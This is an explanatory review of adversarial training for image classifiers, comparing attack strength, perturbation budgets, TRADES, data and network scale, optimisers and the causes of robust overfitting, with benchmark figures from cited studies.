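| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% | 1,941 s |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 1,902 s |
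| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% | 1,996 s |

The benchmark's fast methods used weight averaging, so they should be compared with multi-step PGD that also uses it. PGD without weight averaging scored only 44.33% on CIFAR-10, which would make nearly all the recent fast methods look better than multi-step training. LIET is within half a point of PGD with weight averaging on all three datasets and takes 37% as long on CIFAR-10. NuAT does about as well on CIFAR-10 but fails badly on the two harder datasets, so success on CIFAR-10 alone is weak evidence that a fast method works.

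Plain FGSM training scores 37.28% in this benchmark and zero in Lin's experiments because the benchmark keeps the weights from the epoch with the best accuracy under ten-step PGD. If a run collapses, those weights come from before the collapse. Choosing weights this way is sensible in practice, but the scores don't show how often training fails.

Large differences between runs are one sign of the problem. ELLE, a method that encourages a straight loss surface, averaged 32.46% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce those figures. Under 50-step PGD, the average was 47.19% and the standard deviation was only 8.82 points, so testing with PGD alone would have missed most of the failure.

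Chao Pan helped design LIET, the benchmark and the reset method, so the most favourable results for fast training come largely from one group. Those results also cover only small networks and one perturbation budget. In Lin's experiments, the best fast method scored about 2 points below ten-step PGD at 8, 12 and 16/255. The fast methods of 2026 have closed that gap at 8/255, but Pan's method has no published results at 12 or 16/255, where the random start and free adversarial training collapsed.

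## Does training on stronger examples give more robustness?

Training on stronger examples gives more robustness up to a point. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, training against a ten-step attack instead of a two-step one adds about four percentage points of robust accuracy, but more steps add very little. An attack loss that finds more adversarial examples in tests can even give worse results when used for training. Extra data and larger networks have improved robustness more than stronger training attacks have. One ImageNet network that scores far above the leader of the public ranking was trained against an attack of only two or three steps.

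### PGD training and what it costs

PGD training approximates the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues. For each batch of labelled images, it works as follows:

1. Run K steps of PGD against the current weights, from a random starting point.
2. Treat the finished images as ordinary training data. Compute the loss on them and its gradient with respect to the weights.
3. Update the weights, discard the images and take the next batch.

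Each attack step needs one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. The weight update needs one more of each, so K-step training takes K + 1 forward and K + 1 backward passes per update. The last column of the table applies this to a run of 78,000 updates, which is 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 images.

| Training method | Forward and backward passes per update | Passes of each kind in the whole run |
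|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 78,000 |
| FGSM | 2 | 156,000 |
| Two-step PGD | 3 | 234,000 |
| Ten-step PGD | 11 | 858,000 |

In Lin's timings, an epoch of ten-step PGD took 5.4 times as long as an epoch of the one-step method N-FGSM, close to the 5.5 times predicted by this count.

A defender can make the training attack stronger by giving it more steps, a better loss or a larger budget. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) tested the loss and the budget separately in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. Their baseline was a WideResNet-28-10, a network with 28 layers and 36 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10 with ten PGD steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. They measured robust accuracy with two forms of Auto-PGD and a targeted margin attack, using many restarts. Ten training runs of the baseline averaged 50.80%, with a standard deviation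 of 0.23 points. For each other setting, they trained two networks and kept the one that did better on separate validation images, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

### More steps

The first few steps matter most. In Lin's CIFAR-10 experiments, ten-step PGD training beat two-step training by 4 to 5 points at perturbation budgets from 8/255 to 16/255. At 32/255, where the longer attack took 20 steps, the gap grew to 7.7 points, probably because a larger budget gives the attack a larger region to search.

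On ImageNet, *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) found a similar gain from a single extra step. Its largest transformer had 43.78% robust accuracy after one-step training, and a smaller version of the same design was more robust under Auto-PGD. Retraining the largest one with two steps raised its robust accuracy to 47.60%.

Gowal and colleagues report no significant improvement from training with more than ten attack steps, while fewer than seven often produces networks with masked gradients unless the trainer takes special care. They give no figures, but a plateau near ten steps makes sense for their settings. Eight steps of 2/255 can move a pixel from one edge of the budget to the other, so ten steps are enough to reach any part of the allowed region. Further steps mostly refine an example that already has a high loss, so they barely change the weight update.

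The number of steps in an attack is also only a rough measure of how useful it is for training. One-step N-FGSM did better than two-step PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and on CIFAR-100 it came within 1.1 points of ten-step PGD (22.68% against 23.78%).

### A better loss

Margin losses make strong attacks in tests, so they might also make good training examples. Gowal and colleagues changed only the loss that the attack maximised, and still used cross-entropy to update the weights. One alternative they used was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. An attack that uses it looks for a perturbation that moves the network's output as far as possible from its output on the clean image, whatever the true label is.

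| Loss in the training attack | Clean accuracy | Under 40-step PGD with a margin loss | Under the strong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 84.85% | 53.87% | 50.80% |
| KL divergence | 88.21% | 50.67% | 48.53% |
| Margin | 85.12% | 54.72% | 48.79% |

The network trained on margin-loss examples looks the most robust of the three under PGD, but it is two points worse than the baseline under the stronger attacks. The same pattern was more pronounced with half a million extra training images, where the network's accuracy dropped from 61.53% under PGD to 55.18% under the stronger attacks. Gowal and colleagues read these drops as a sign of gradient masking, meaning that the network had learned to resist the kind of search that produced its training examples but was less able to resist others. FGSM-trained networks have a more severe form of this problem.

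An attack that is good at exposing errors in a trained network can be a poor source of training data, because the network can adapt to the attack over thousands of training updates.

### A larger budget

Training with a larger budget than the one used in testing gives the network some room for error. Gowal and colleagues raised the training budget by 10% and 20% and kept the test budget at 8/255:

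| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean, with extra images | Robust, with extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| 8.8/255 | 82.13% | 51.65% | 90.16% | 58.72% |
| 9.6/255 | 83.60% | 51.81% | 89.39% | 58.77% |

Without extra images, the first increase added 0.85 points and the second added only 0.16, less than the variation between baseline runs. With extra images, the full 20% increase added 0.36 points. Clean accuracy was lower at both larger budgets, but it varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 1.2 points) that the exact size of the drop is unclear.

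The gains can't continue for long, because with a large enough budget the attack produces training images that no longer match their labels. Larger budgets also affect overfitting, which the next section covers.

### TRADES and the price in clean accuracy

PGD training never shows the network a clean image, so its loss can't tell a network that does well on clean images from one that doesn't. TRADES, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced in 2019, separates the two goals. As Gowal and colleagues write it, the loss for one image is

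L(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D( f(x + δ), f(x) )

Here f gives the network's probabilities for each label and D is the KL divergence. The first term rewards the right answer on the clean image. The second term penalises any shift in the network's output when the image is changed within the budget, even if the output on the clean image was wrong. The constant β sets the weight of stability relative to accuracy.

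Suppose there are two classes. One network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 after the worst allowed change, while another gives it 0.6 in both cases. PGD training assigns both a loss of 0.51 because it uses only the attacked image. Under TRADES, the first network's loss is 0.11 + 0.31β and the second's is 0.51. With β = 1, the first network has the lower loss, at 0.42. With β = 6, its loss is 1.97, so training favours the second network, which is less confident on the clean image but more stable.

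In the comparison by Gowal and colleagues, TRADES raised robust accuracy by 1.11 points, from 50.80% to 51.91%, and lowered clean accuracy by 2.11 points, from 84.85% to 82.74%. With the extra images, it raised robust accuracy by 1.0 point and lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the network will face an attacker.

Plain PGD training can make nearly the same trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. With a budget of 9.6/255 and no extra images, it reached 51.81% robust accuracy and 83.60% clean accuracy. TRADES did not improve in the same way when Gowal and colleagues gave it a larger budget, possibly because β already controls the trade-off. With extra images, TRADES still had about 0.7 points higher robust accuracy than PGD training at its best budget, but its clean accuracy was again lower.

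A related method, MART, gives more weight to images that the network misclassifies. It matched TRADES on robust accuracy when trained without extra data, but fell slightly below plain PGD training when both used extra data. One large MART network scored 71.08% under 20-step PGD and 60.63% under the stronger attacks, so testing it only with PGD would have overstated its robustness by more than ten points.

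### Training on weaker examples on purpose

Early in training, a network classifies even clean images poorly. The strongest adversarial examples may then lie so deep in the region of another class that fitting them distorts what the network has just learned. This is the main argument for starting with weaker examples, which also take less computation to produce.

Curriculum adversarial training, which Cai and colleagues proposed in 2018, strengthens the attack during training. It starts with few or no PGD steps and adds more once accuracy against the current attack stops improving. The batches keep some weaker examples so that the network stays accurate on them. The method's published results predate AutoAttack, and tests from that period often overestimated robustness.

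Friendly adversarial training, from Zhang, Xu and colleagues in 2020, adjusts the difficulty for each image. It runs PGD but checks the predicted label after every step. Once the network misclassifies the image, the attack takes a small, preset number of further steps (possibly none) and stops. If the network never misclassifies the image, the attack takes all its steps.

In the one-input example from the section on multi-step attacks, ordinary PGD with steps of 0.2 continues to δ = 0.4, where the margin is lowest. The friendly attack stops at δ = 0.2, where the margin has just turned negative.

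The worst point, at 0.4, is left out of the training data at first, but the attack runs again after every update. Once the network classifies δ = 0.2 correctly, the attack continues past it to the next error, so the examples get harder as the network improves. If no step causes an error, the image receives the same full attack as in PGD training. The method saves the most computation early on, when the network misclassifies nearly every image after a step or two.

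Friendly training and TRADES score almost the same under AutoAttack. RobustBench lists a WideResNet-34-10 from the friendly-training paper at 53.51% robust and 84.52% clean accuracy, and the original TRADES network of the same size at 53.08% and 84.92%. The two networks also differ in other training settings, so the 0.4-point lead in robust accuracy is not good evidence that friendly examples are better. But the scores suggest that stopping the attack early does little harm to robustness.

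Another line of work adds "inverse" adversarial examples, which are images changed to lower the loss. The change pushes the network towards a more confident correct answer, which then serves as a target for the attacked version of the image. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, found that the added confidence often comes from the background. As the inverse change grew, the network's attention shifted from the object to its surroundings. For many ImageNet classes the background also helps the network recognise the object, so removing it entirely isn't a solution.

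### What data and size add

The same study by Gowal and colleagues allows a direct comparison between strengthening the attack and changing other parts of training. Each row of the table gives the effect of one change to the baseline on robust accuracy, in percentage points.

| Change | CIFAR-10 images only | With 500,000 extra images |
|---|---|---|
| Margin loss in the training attack | −2.0 | −3.2 |
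| Training budget 20% larger | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| TRADES loss | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Swish activation function in place of ReLU | +0.8 | +1.1 |
| Averaging the weights over recent updates | +1.4 | +0.7 |
| WideResNet-34-20, about five times as many weights | +2.1 | not reported |

The extra images alone raised robust accuracy by 7.6 points, from 50.80% to 58.41%, which is more than the sum of the gains in either column. They also raised clean accuracy by six points, whereas stronger attacks and TRADES tended to lower it while improving robustness.

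The images came from a large unlabelled collection, and an ordinary classifier labelled them. Their relevance mattered as well as their number. In a second set, which Gowal and colleagues selected themselves, increasing the number of images from 200,000 to 500,000 added 1.8 points, but increasing it further to a million lost 0.2. They had ranked the images by how confidently a classifier placed them in one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so the images added later were less likely to show an object from those classes, such as an aeroplane or a cat.

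Combining TRADES, weight averaging, Swish and a network with 267 million weights brought robust accuracy to 57.20% without extra data and 65.88% with it. The attack still used ten steps with a budget of 8/255. Without extra data, increasing the network's size alone added little, since a network with 186 million weights and the same improvements already reached 56.86%.

Later work replaced collected images with generated ones. A WideResNet-70-16 from 2023, trained on 50 million images generated by a diffusion model, reached 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy, according to a copy of an older RobustBench ranking that Carlini uses in a test question for language models. That robust accuracy is 13.5 points higher than that of the same-sized network Gowal and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 alone, although the training procedures also differed in other ways.

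*Auto-ART* (2026) gives a RobustBench score of 43.21% for the 2020 network that Wong, Rice and Kolter trained with one-step attacks from a random start, which is 27 points below the 2023 network. In Lin's experiments, replacing the same kind of one-step attack with ten-step PGD added about 4 points, so the stronger attack probably explains only a small part of the gap.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted formulas that predict robust accuracy from the size of the network, the amount of data and the quality of the synthetic images. According to the formulas, earlier record holders had used their computation inefficiently, and balancing these factors better brought the best CIFAR-10 network to about 74% under AutoAttack. The formulas also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%,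 however much computation went into training. People who looked at the attacked images also scored only about 90%, because some of the changes had made the picture look like something else. If that estimate is right, the last ten points reflect a flaw in the test, and the remaining gap in 2024 was about 16 points rather than 26.

Model size can matter more than the amount of data when training does not use an attack. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 survey of existing vision models, found that ten times as much data lowered the attack success rate by about 3.2% on average, while a model ten times as large lowered it by about 13.4%. The survey compared models that differed in many respects, so these figures do not predict the results of adversarial training. But they suggest that extra images help much more when the network is trained on attacked versions of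 them.

### Optimisers and activation functions

The optimiser turns the gradient of the loss into a change in the weights. Most adversarial training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which steps along the gradient with some momentum. AdamW, which is common in other areas, rescales the step for each weight separately. Muon, introduced in 2024, adjusts the update to each weight matrix as a whole so that the update has roughly equal strength in every direction, which stops a few directions from dominating.

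*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares these optimisers with ten steps of Auto-PGD as the training attack. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for the best weights from each run. ViT-B and ViT-L are vision transformers.

| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 45.81% | 39.64% | 43.86% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 44.11% | 42.47% | 46.71% |
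| WideResNet-34-20 | 41.12% | 42.59% | 46.58% |
| ViT-B | 30.97% | 12.12% | 30.36% |
| ViT-L | 34.26% | 12.85% | 31.79% |

Muon beats SGD by 2.6 and 5.5 points on the two wide networks and loses on the other three. Training takes about the same time with either. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet against a mixture of L∞ and L1 attacks, L∞ robust accuracy on 2,000 test images was 22.22% with SGD, 19.04% with Muon, and 7.62% with AdamW.

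The gains on the wide networks are less impressive beside older results. Gowal and colleagues trained the same WideResNet-34-20 with SGD and ten-step PGD and got 52.91%, almost 12 points more than the SGD result here and 6 more than Muon's. SGD's results in the table also get worse as the convolutional networks grow, while Gowal and colleagues found the opposite. Yan and colleagues started these networks at a learning rate of 1.0, ten times the usual value that Gowal and colleagues used. This may have hurt SGD. Muon seems to work better than SGD at this rate, but the study doesn't show whether it would beat well-tuned SGD.

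Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights that can be changed slightly with little harm. On WideResNet-34-10, it reached 46.08%, close to Muon, and unlike Muon it lost no robustness between its best and final weights. In a separate comparison using L2 attacks, it took about 12% longer to train.

The activation function, which each unit of the network applies to its input, can also change robust accuracy under a fixed attack. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied how sharply the function bends and trained networks with three existing methods, including TRADES. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was highest when the function's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, for two network sizes and on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The largest second derivative of the standard Swish function is only 0.5,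 so a sharper version might add to the gain that Gowal and colleagues measured. Yu, Su and Zhu trained each setting only once, so the limits of the range are approximate.

### The best results by 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) collected the 186 adversarially trained networks in the RobustBench ranking. The most robust CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% on clean images. The most robust ImageNet network at 4/255 had 62.12% and 78.80%. Both networks use MeanSparse, which modifies a robust network after training, so their final improvement did not come from a stronger training attack.

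Better results may exist, because the newest network in the ranking dates from 2024. Wang's classifier add-on reached 76.4% on CIFAR-10 in 2026, under attacks that Wang built.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a much higher figure on ImageNet. Its very large vision transformer, ViT-g/14, reached 71.0% robust accuracy under L∞ AutoAttack, 11.4 points above the previous record, and 83.9% clean accuracy. Training began with 5.12 billion image presentations, drawn mainly from a huge web collection. These images were 84 by 84 pixels, which is about a seventh as many pixels as the usual 224 by 224. Training finished with far fewer presentations at higher resolution.

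The training attack took two or three steps. Ten steps would have needed about three to four times as many passes per update, and Wang and colleagues used their computation for a larger network and more images instead. Their result shows that a weak training attack can produce a network that is robust under a strong test, though training with ten steps might still have added robustness.

Even the best robust networks classify clean images less accurately than ordinary ones. Bunzel compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same design and found that the robust networks were less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. The gap is smaller for the most robust networks. On CIFAR-10, the ten most robust were on average 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier, compared with 12.0 points for all 98 robust networks.

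## Does overfitting get worse when the training examples are stronger?

Whether overfitting gets worse depends on what makes the examples stronger. On CIFAR-10, robust overfitting gets worse as the perturbation budget grows to 8/255, but lowers robust accuracy by fewer percentage points at larger budgets. Taking more attack steps makes little difference in the few comparisons that exist. Training on images that are hard to classify makes robust overfitting much worse, but much of that difficulty comes from the images and their labels rather than the attack. The worst cases of overfitting to one particular attack come from training with the weakest attack.

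### The argument in its best form

Examples from an iterative attack depend on fine details of one network, which is why they often transfer badly to others. Retraining can change those details without making the network more robust in general. The network then classifies the old examples correctly because it has learned to recognise them, but a new run of the attack finds new errors. FGSM examples depend less on such details, so a network may have to learn something more general to fit them.

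"Overfitting" can mean three different outcomes here:

- **Overfitting to a fixed set:** the network classifies stored adversarial examples correctly but fails when someone runs the same attack again on the new weights.
- **Overfitting to one attack:** the network resists new runs of the training attack but fails against other attacks.
- **Robust overfitting:** robust accuracy on test images falls late in adversarial training while it still rises on training images.

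The argument applies most directly to fixed sets of adversarial examples. In adversarial training, the examples change after every update, so the network has no fixed example to memorise. But it can still memorise the images and the regions around them, because in a run of 200 epochs it trains on 200 attacked versions of each one.

### Retraining on a fixed set

Thakur, Ding and Li (2020) tested fixed augmentation with four attacks in *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*. For each attack, they built 50,000 adversarial examples against a CIFAR-10 network, added them to the 50,000 clean training images and retrained. They tested the new network on adversarial versions of the 10,000 test images, then ran the attack again. The fooling ratio is the share of images on which the attack succeeds.

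| Attack | Fooling ratio before retraining | Accuracy on held-out adversarial examples after retraining | Fooling ratio when rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner (L2) | 100% | 90.8% | 99% |
| DeepFool | 99% | 90.1% | 99% |
| FGSM | 92.8% | 90.2% | 44.7% |
| Universal pattern | 82% | 91.1% | 13% |

The last attack trains a second network to produce a single pattern, which it adds to every image. For all four attacks, the retrained network classified the held-out adversarial examples almost as well as clean images. However, the Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool still succeeded when run again on the retrained network, while FGSM's fooling ratio fell by more than half. On Tiny ImageNet, FGSM's fooling ratio similarly fell from 98% to 48%, while the ratios for the two stronger attacks stayed at 99%.

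These results match the argument, but they are weak evidence that stronger examples cause more overfitting. The Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool had no fixed budget, so they could keep increasing the change to the input until the attack succeeded. In the four-input classifier from the first section, the clean input has a score of 0.3 and lies 0.11 from the decision boundary in L2 distance. If a repair raised the score to 3 without changing the weights, the distance would increase tenfold to 1.1, but DeepFool would still have a fooling ratio of 100%. Thakur and colleagues don't report the size of the changes before and after retraining, so their networks may have gained some robustness that the fooling ratio doesn't show.

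The rerun with FGSM, by contrast, may overstate the improvement, because networks trained on FGSM examples often learn to make FGSM produce weak attacks. Running PGD at the same budget (0.07, or about 18/255) would have shown how much of the improvement was real.

Increasing the number of stored FGSM examples from 9,000 to 50,000 lowered the fooling ratio on CIFAR-10 only from 47.8% to 44.7%. The main limit seems to be that the examples were all generated from the network's old weights. This supports regenerating examples during training, but it doesn't show that strong stored examples are worse than weak ones. A fair test would store FGSM and PGD examples made at the same budget, retrain one copy of the network on each set, and attack both copies with the same strong attack.

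### Overfitting to one attack

When training regenerates its adversarial examples, a stronger attack usually reduces overfitting to that attack. Catastrophic overfitting, for example, mainly affects one-step training. Changing the attack's loss can increase overfitting. Gowal and colleagues trained a network with a margin loss, and it did better than their baseline under PGD but worse under stronger attacks.

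Training on examples from strong gradient-based attacks can still leave other kinds of error unrepaired. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) compared FGSM and PGD with DeepHunter, a tool that transforms images to find inputs that produce new patterns of activity in the network. DeepHunter found fewer errors than the gradient-based attacks, but retraining on examples from either approach did not repair the errors found by the other.

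One possible reason is that DeepHunter can rotate and blur images, but gradient-based attacks don't. Yang and colleagues tested this by restricting DeepHunter to differentiable changes, such as small shifts in pixel values. Retraining on gradient-based examples still did not repair the errors DeepHunter found, so the mismatch comes at least partly from how each method searches.

### Robust overfitting

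In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed that adversarial training can make a network less robust if it continues for too long. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD and cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, after 100 and 150 epochs. Shortly after the first cut, robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8%. By the end of training, it had fallen to 48.6%, although the network kept improving on attacked training images. Its clean test accuracy rose from 86.1% to 86.6%, so clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

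The cut in learning rate isn't the only cause of the loss of robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues also saw a decline when they lowered the rate gradually, and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the decline began before the first cut. Wider networks reached higher peak robust accuracy but also lost robustness if training continued.

Robust accuracy fell most on ImageNet, where Rice and colleagues continued training two robust networks that another group had released. At an L∞ budget of 4/255, it fell from 37.3% at its best to an average of 14.5% over the last five epochs. This drop of 22.8 points is almost three times the drop on CIFAR-10, where the budget was twice as large. However, the two experiments also used different images, networks and training schedules, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the budget.

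#### More attack steps

Rice and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks on FGSM examples with a random start. In the L∞ runs, they shortened the step to 7/255 to prevent catastrophic overfitting, which would have hidden any slower decline in robust accuracy. The table shows robust accuracy at the best weights and averaged over the last five epochs.

| Training attack | Norm and budget | Best | Final | Drop in points |
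|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step PGD | L∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| FGSM with random start | L∞, 8/255 | 46.3% | 40.2% | 6.1 |
| Ten-step PGD | L2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 |
| FGSM with random start | L2, 128/255 | 70.8% | 68.4% | 2.4 |

Networks trained with PGD lost slightly more of their robust accuracy than those trained with FGSM in both norms. In the L∞ runs, the PGD network lost 14% of its best robust accuracy and the FGSM network lost 13%. In the L2 runs, the difference of 0.3 points was smaller than the variation between the last few epochs of the PGD run. Rice and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting has more to do with how adversarial training generalises than with the strength of the training attack.

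FGSM training can fail in two ways. In catastrophic overfitting, the network fails against PGD even on its training images. In robust overfitting, it still resists PGD on the training images, but its resistance on new images declines. Adding steps to the attack used in training largely prevents catastrophic overfitting but barely changes robust overfitting.

Robey and his co-authors claim that training on BETA, which aims directly at misclassification, avoids robust overfitting. If so, training on a stronger attack can reduce overfitting. But BETA uses a margin too, so a network trained on it could also look more robust under PGD than it is. A flat learning curve would be convincing if it also appeared when robustness was measured with AutoAttack.

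#### A larger budget

The evidence that overfitting depends on the perturbation budget is stronger. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, trained CIFAR-10 networks at budgets of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255. Late in training, robust accuracy declined only slightly at 2/255 and declined more at larger budgets. In standard training, which amounts to a budget of zero, clean accuracy usually doesn't decline in this way.

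Above 8/255, the trend reverses:

| Training budget | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Drop in points | Share of best accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.8% | 42.5% | 5.3 | 11% |
| 12/255 | 38.7% | 34.1% | 4.6 | 12% |
| 16/255 | 31.3% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 10% |

Networks trained at larger budgets have less robust accuracy to lose. The last column shows that networks lose about the same share of it at all three budgets, so the smaller drop at larger budgets doesn't necessarily mean that they overfit less.

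Wei and colleagues attribute both trends to the features the network uses. Some features, such as a horse's mane, belong to a single class, while others, such as the wheels on cars and trucks, belong to several. Wheels help the network distinguish a truck from a frog, but they also raise the score for "car". Once the training loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on wheels. It then makes more mistakes on new images because it has lost useful evidence.

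To measure how much the classes share features, Wei and colleagues calculated how much each feature in the network's last layer contributed to the score of the correct class under attack. They averaged these contributions within each class, computed the cosine similarity between the averages for each pair of classes, and added up the positive values. With an attack budget of 8/255, the total fell from 25.6 for the best weights to 9.0 for the final ones. CIFAR-10 has 90 ordered pairs of classes, so the average similarity fell from about 0.28 to 0.10. At 16/255, the total started lower, at 17.5, and fell to 8.4. On this account, networks trained with very large budgets learn fewer shared features to begin with, so they have fewer to lose.

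They also analysed a toy problem with three classes. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares one. A feature that is present has an average value of μ and a standard deviation of σ, and an absent one is zero. The network gives weight w₁ to a class's own feature and w₂ to its shared features. Under the worst L∞ change of size ε, the average margin works out as

w₁(μ − 2ε) + w₂(μ − σ/√π − 2ε)

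The extra term σ/√π appears because the attacker can choose the closer of the two rival classes. Training maximises this margin with a penalty on large weights, so each weight stays above zero only while its bracket is positive. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the shared features lose all their weight once ε passes 0.36, while a class's own feature keeps some until ε reaches 0.5. Wei and colleagues prove that raising w₂ from zero up to w₁ always makes a correct answer under attack more likely, so when ε is above 0.36, training discards shared features that would have helped the model classify correctly under attack.

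The toy problem shows how a larger budget can push a network away from useful features. But it describes only the end of training, so it doesn't explain why robust accuracy first rises and then falls. The measurements fill part of that gap by showing that shared features and robust accuracy decline together, but they don't prove that one causes the other.

#### Harder images

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, kept the attack the same and varied the training images. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images from easiest to hardest by their average loss under attack over a whole training run. The ranking barely changed with the network's design or the length of training, but it depended on the type of attack. The easiest images within each class looked very similar, while the hardest were more varied, and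 some of the hardest were ambiguous or mislabeled.

Liu and colleagues then trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs on the 10,000 easiest, 10,000 random or 10,000 hardest images, with equal numbers from each class. With ten-step PGD at 8/255, robust accuracy on the test set declined during training on the random images but not on the easiest ones. Training on the hardest images failed altogether and led to even more severe overfitting. They found the same pattern on other datasets, at other budgets and in the L2 norm, and the overfitting became more severe as the budget grew.

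Without an attack, the hardest images did much less damage, and networks trained on them still reached a reasonable test accuracy. The attack could matter because it makes a wrong label affect more images. In ordinary training, the network can fit a mislabelled image by making an exception for a single point. In PGD training at 8/255, it has to give the wrong label to every image within that distance, which may include images much like those in the test set, and a larger budget covers even more images.

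When Liu and colleagues trained on the whole dataset, the loss fell first on the easiest images. Later in training, it fell fastest on the hardest images, when robust accuracy on the test set began to decline. The timing alone is weak evidence, because a cut in the learning rate could cause both changes. The experiments with separate groups of images are more convincing, because only the choice of images differed.

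Hard images do harm when the network fits them too closely, but they can still be useful if training stops early. When Liu and colleagues added images in order of difficulty, starting with the easiest, the extra images improved the network only with early stopping.

### How the budget enters the theory

Liu and colleagues also derived the robust test error of a linear classifier trained on easy or hard data. Each group of examples has its two classes centred at a distance r on either side of the origin, so a small r means that the classes overlap more. The classifier trains on one group, and the test data contain all of them. If the classifier has many more inputs than training examples and can separate those examples even under attack, its robust error at an L2 budget of ε is, with high probability,

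R(r, ε) = sum over groups k of pₖ · Φ( rₖ · g(r) − ε )

Here r is the distance for the training group, and pₖ and rₖ are the share and distance of test group k. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. g(r) measures how well the learned weights point in the right direction. It grows with r, so training on easier data gives better weights.

For example, suppose that half the test data have a distance of 2 and half have a distance of 4, and that g is 0.6 after training on the hard group and 0.9 after training on the easy one. The formula gives these robust error rates:

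| Budget ε | Trained on hard data | Trained on easy data | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2% | 1.8% | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 13.5% | 4.9% | 8.6 |
| 0.8 | 20.0% | 8.1% | 11.9 |

Liu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the difference always grows with the budget ε. But g doesn't depend on ε. Training converges to the same direction at every budget for which the data stay separable, so the errors increase only because the test attack is stronger. The formula supports the claim that hard data lead to worse weights, but it doesn't show that a larger training budget does.

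For neural networks, Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. A high constant means that a small change to an image can have a large effect. For a network with many weights and two classes, the bound is roughly

(γ / 128) · √( n·m / (c·b·log(4WJ/γ)) ), with γ = s² + h² − C

There are n training examples, m input values and b weights, while c, W and J are constants that describe the data and the network. The hardness of the data is represented by s², which measures how unpredictable the labels are. C is the average squared error on the adversarial training examples, so the bound rises as the network fits them more closely. The bound depends on the attacker's budget through h, which measures how far an attacker can move the network's output. A larger budget can't reduce h if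 C stays the same.

C may not stay the same in practice, because a larger budget also makes the training examples harder to fit. If C rises by more than h² does, the bound falls. This could be one reason networks lose fewer points above 8/255, although Liu and colleagues don't apply the bound to that case.

The bound is also a poor guide to the actual size of the Lipschitz constant. For 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-18 with about 11 million weights, the bound is a few hundredths at most, if c is around 1. The numerical estimates in the same paper range from about 59,000 to 5.7 million for L∞ training. These are upper limits, so the true values may be much lower, but the estimates differ in the direction the theory suggests. The estimate for the network trained on hard images was 12 times that for the network trained on easy ones at 2/255, and 39 times at 8/255. The pattern was less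 regular in the L2 norm, where the estimate for easy images was lower at the largest budget than at the smallest.

### Reducing robust overfitting

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and kept the weights with the best robust accuracy on them. On a ResNet-18, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, almost the same as the 53.3% they got by choosing the weights on the test set itself. Early stopping also removed the apparent advantage of TRADES over PGD training. The published TRADES result came from weights saved before the decline, so comparing it with fully trained PGD networks had been unfair.

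#### Changing the targets and weights of hard images

Softer targets reduce the pressure to fit every label exactly. In knowledge distillation, a network learns partly from the probabilities that an already trained network outputs, which might give a picture of a truck a small probability of being a car. According to Wei and colleagues, soft-label methods like this can raise the robust accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks from about 41% to 48%. In their own distillation experiment, the network kept most of its shared features to the end of training.

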